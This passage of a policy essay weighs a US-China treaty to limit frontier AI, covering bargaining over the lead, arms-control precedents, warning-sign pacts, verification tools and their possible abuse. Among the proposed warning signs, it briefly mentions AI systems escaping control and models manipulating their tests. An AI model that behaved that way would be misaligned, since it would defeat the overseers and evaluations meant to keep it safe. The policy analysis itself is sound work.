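| Let China close half the gap | +2.5 | +2.5 |

Each country rejects the other's favourite terms, but both gain from the compromise. If both governments became less worried about the race, so that avoiding it was worth 3 less to each, the compromise would be worth −0.5 to each and no other split of the gains would satisfy both. Disagreement over the lead therefore prevents a deal only if the shared danger looks small compared with the value of winning, or if neither side can trust the compromise to last.

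Some history supports this more hopeful view. Negotiators don't have to agree on why they want a treaty, since it can serve several purposes at once. Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that successful treaties have often done so. His example is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, whose American supporters managed to promote disarmament, stability and their own country's advantage together.

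States have also accepted unequal terms when they were frightened enough. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and bars its other members from having them. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) attributes states' acceptance of the treaty's intrusive inspections to their strong belief in the danger of nuclear war. The precedent is weaker for China because it already has a frontier AI industry, while most of the countries that accepted those inspections had no nuclear weapons to give up.

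### A pact without trust

States might sign if they agree about even one danger. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026), by a former head of Israel's authority against money laundering and terrorist financing, proposes a pact limited to preventing AI systems from escaping control or helping somebody cause a biological catastrophe. Neither country gains from either outcome, though Wagman doesn't expect them to agree soon on surveillance, censorship or military AI.

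The two governments would agree on warning signs instead of negotiating a speed limit for AI. These signs could include AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research on its own, or models making more sophisticated attempts to manipulate their tests. When the signs showed that a dangerous ability was approaching faster than the safeguards, both countries would slow or pause specified kinds of development. Verification would not have to be perfect, as long as cheating was detectable enough and its consequences were serious enough to make compliance the better choice. A War on the Rocks analysis of past agreements supports part of her case, finding that arms control is possible in tense periods as well as calmer ones.

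Wagman's pact doesn't rely on trust, so it needs verification even more. Some of her warning signs would also be harder to check than a chip count. For example, an inspector would have trouble measuring what share of a laboratory's research AI had done, and the laboratory would have good reason to credit its human staff instead.

The pact also depends on both governments fearing the same thing at the same time. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* suggests that the longer the world goes without a nuclear attack, the harder it becomes to generate the concern that drove Cold War negotiators. AI has produced alarming incidents but no catastrophe, so governments may also find it easy to put off dealing with its dangers.

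### Excuses and abuses

A leader who opposes any limit on AI can say "verification first" and sound responsible. Unless the leader also names a standard that the tools could meet, saying this commits them to nothing. The test-ban disputes of the 1980s suggest that officials will use demands for verification to resist limits they oppose.

A treaty might also lose supporters while states wait for tools that satisfy everybody. Barnett expects AI companies to grow more powerful and lobby against restraint, and societies to depend more on AI. Companies that sell verification tools, meanwhile, benefit if people believe that tools are the main thing a treaty lacks.

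The tools could also do harm. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that verification methods could be misused, and that research on them could guide evaders. Some of Barnett's proposals show how far the tools might reach. He suggests that governments require new AI chips to prove their location in order to work, and steer small buyers towards renting chips from cloud companies. He also describes an approach to verifying limits on research in which governments would track AI researchers and interview them regularly.

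He makes these suggestions to keep a future halt possible, and concentrated chips would be easier to monitor. But whoever controlled the location system might be able to disable a university's computers, or another country's. A government with a register of AI researchers and a right to question them could use these powers against critics. Moving small users onto rented chips would give a few large companies more power over who can use AI.

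The risk varies widely between tools. A government would learn little about its citizens from a camera that counts chips leaving a building, but a great deal from a tap that stored customers' conversations. This is another reason to want taps that release only hashes and sealed clusters that release only a verdict. No comparable filter exists for interviews with scientists, so limits on research need stronger legal safeguards than limits on large training runs. Expiry dates, independent courts and public reports on how officials use the data would help, but these safeguards are weakest in the countries where abuse is most likely.

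### Telling a shortage of tools from a shortage of will

Koopmanschap and Barten concede that legal, commercial and sovereignty problems may stop a treaty before technical ones do. Governments' behaviour would be some evidence of which obstacle matters most.

| What to watch | If tools are the main obstacle | If will is the main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Standards | Governments say what size of violation the tools must catch, and how reliably | They ask for "robust" verification and leave it undefined |
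| Budgets | They pay for research and testing | They leave it to a few small teams |
| Agreements that existing methods can check | They sign them | They avoid those too |
| A tool that passes an agreed test | They move on to the terms of the treaty | They raise the standard without new evidence |

The evidence in December 2026 points more to a lack of will than a lack of tools. Milton estimates that the whole verification field has received very little money. The United States and China have not agreed to exchange lists of their large data centres, although satellites could already check much of the information in them.

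This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a shortage of tools can reduce political will. Officials who assume that nobody could ever verify a limit on training have little reason to fund research, define a standard or put political effort into a list of buildings, so their behaviour would look the same as indifference.

A conditional offer would better distinguish the two explanations. One government could propose a treaty that took effect only after the tools had passed a specified test, run by both countries. A rival held back only by the fear of cheating would have little reason to refuse. If it did refuse, the two governments could discuss whether it objected to the test, to the terms or to any limit at all.
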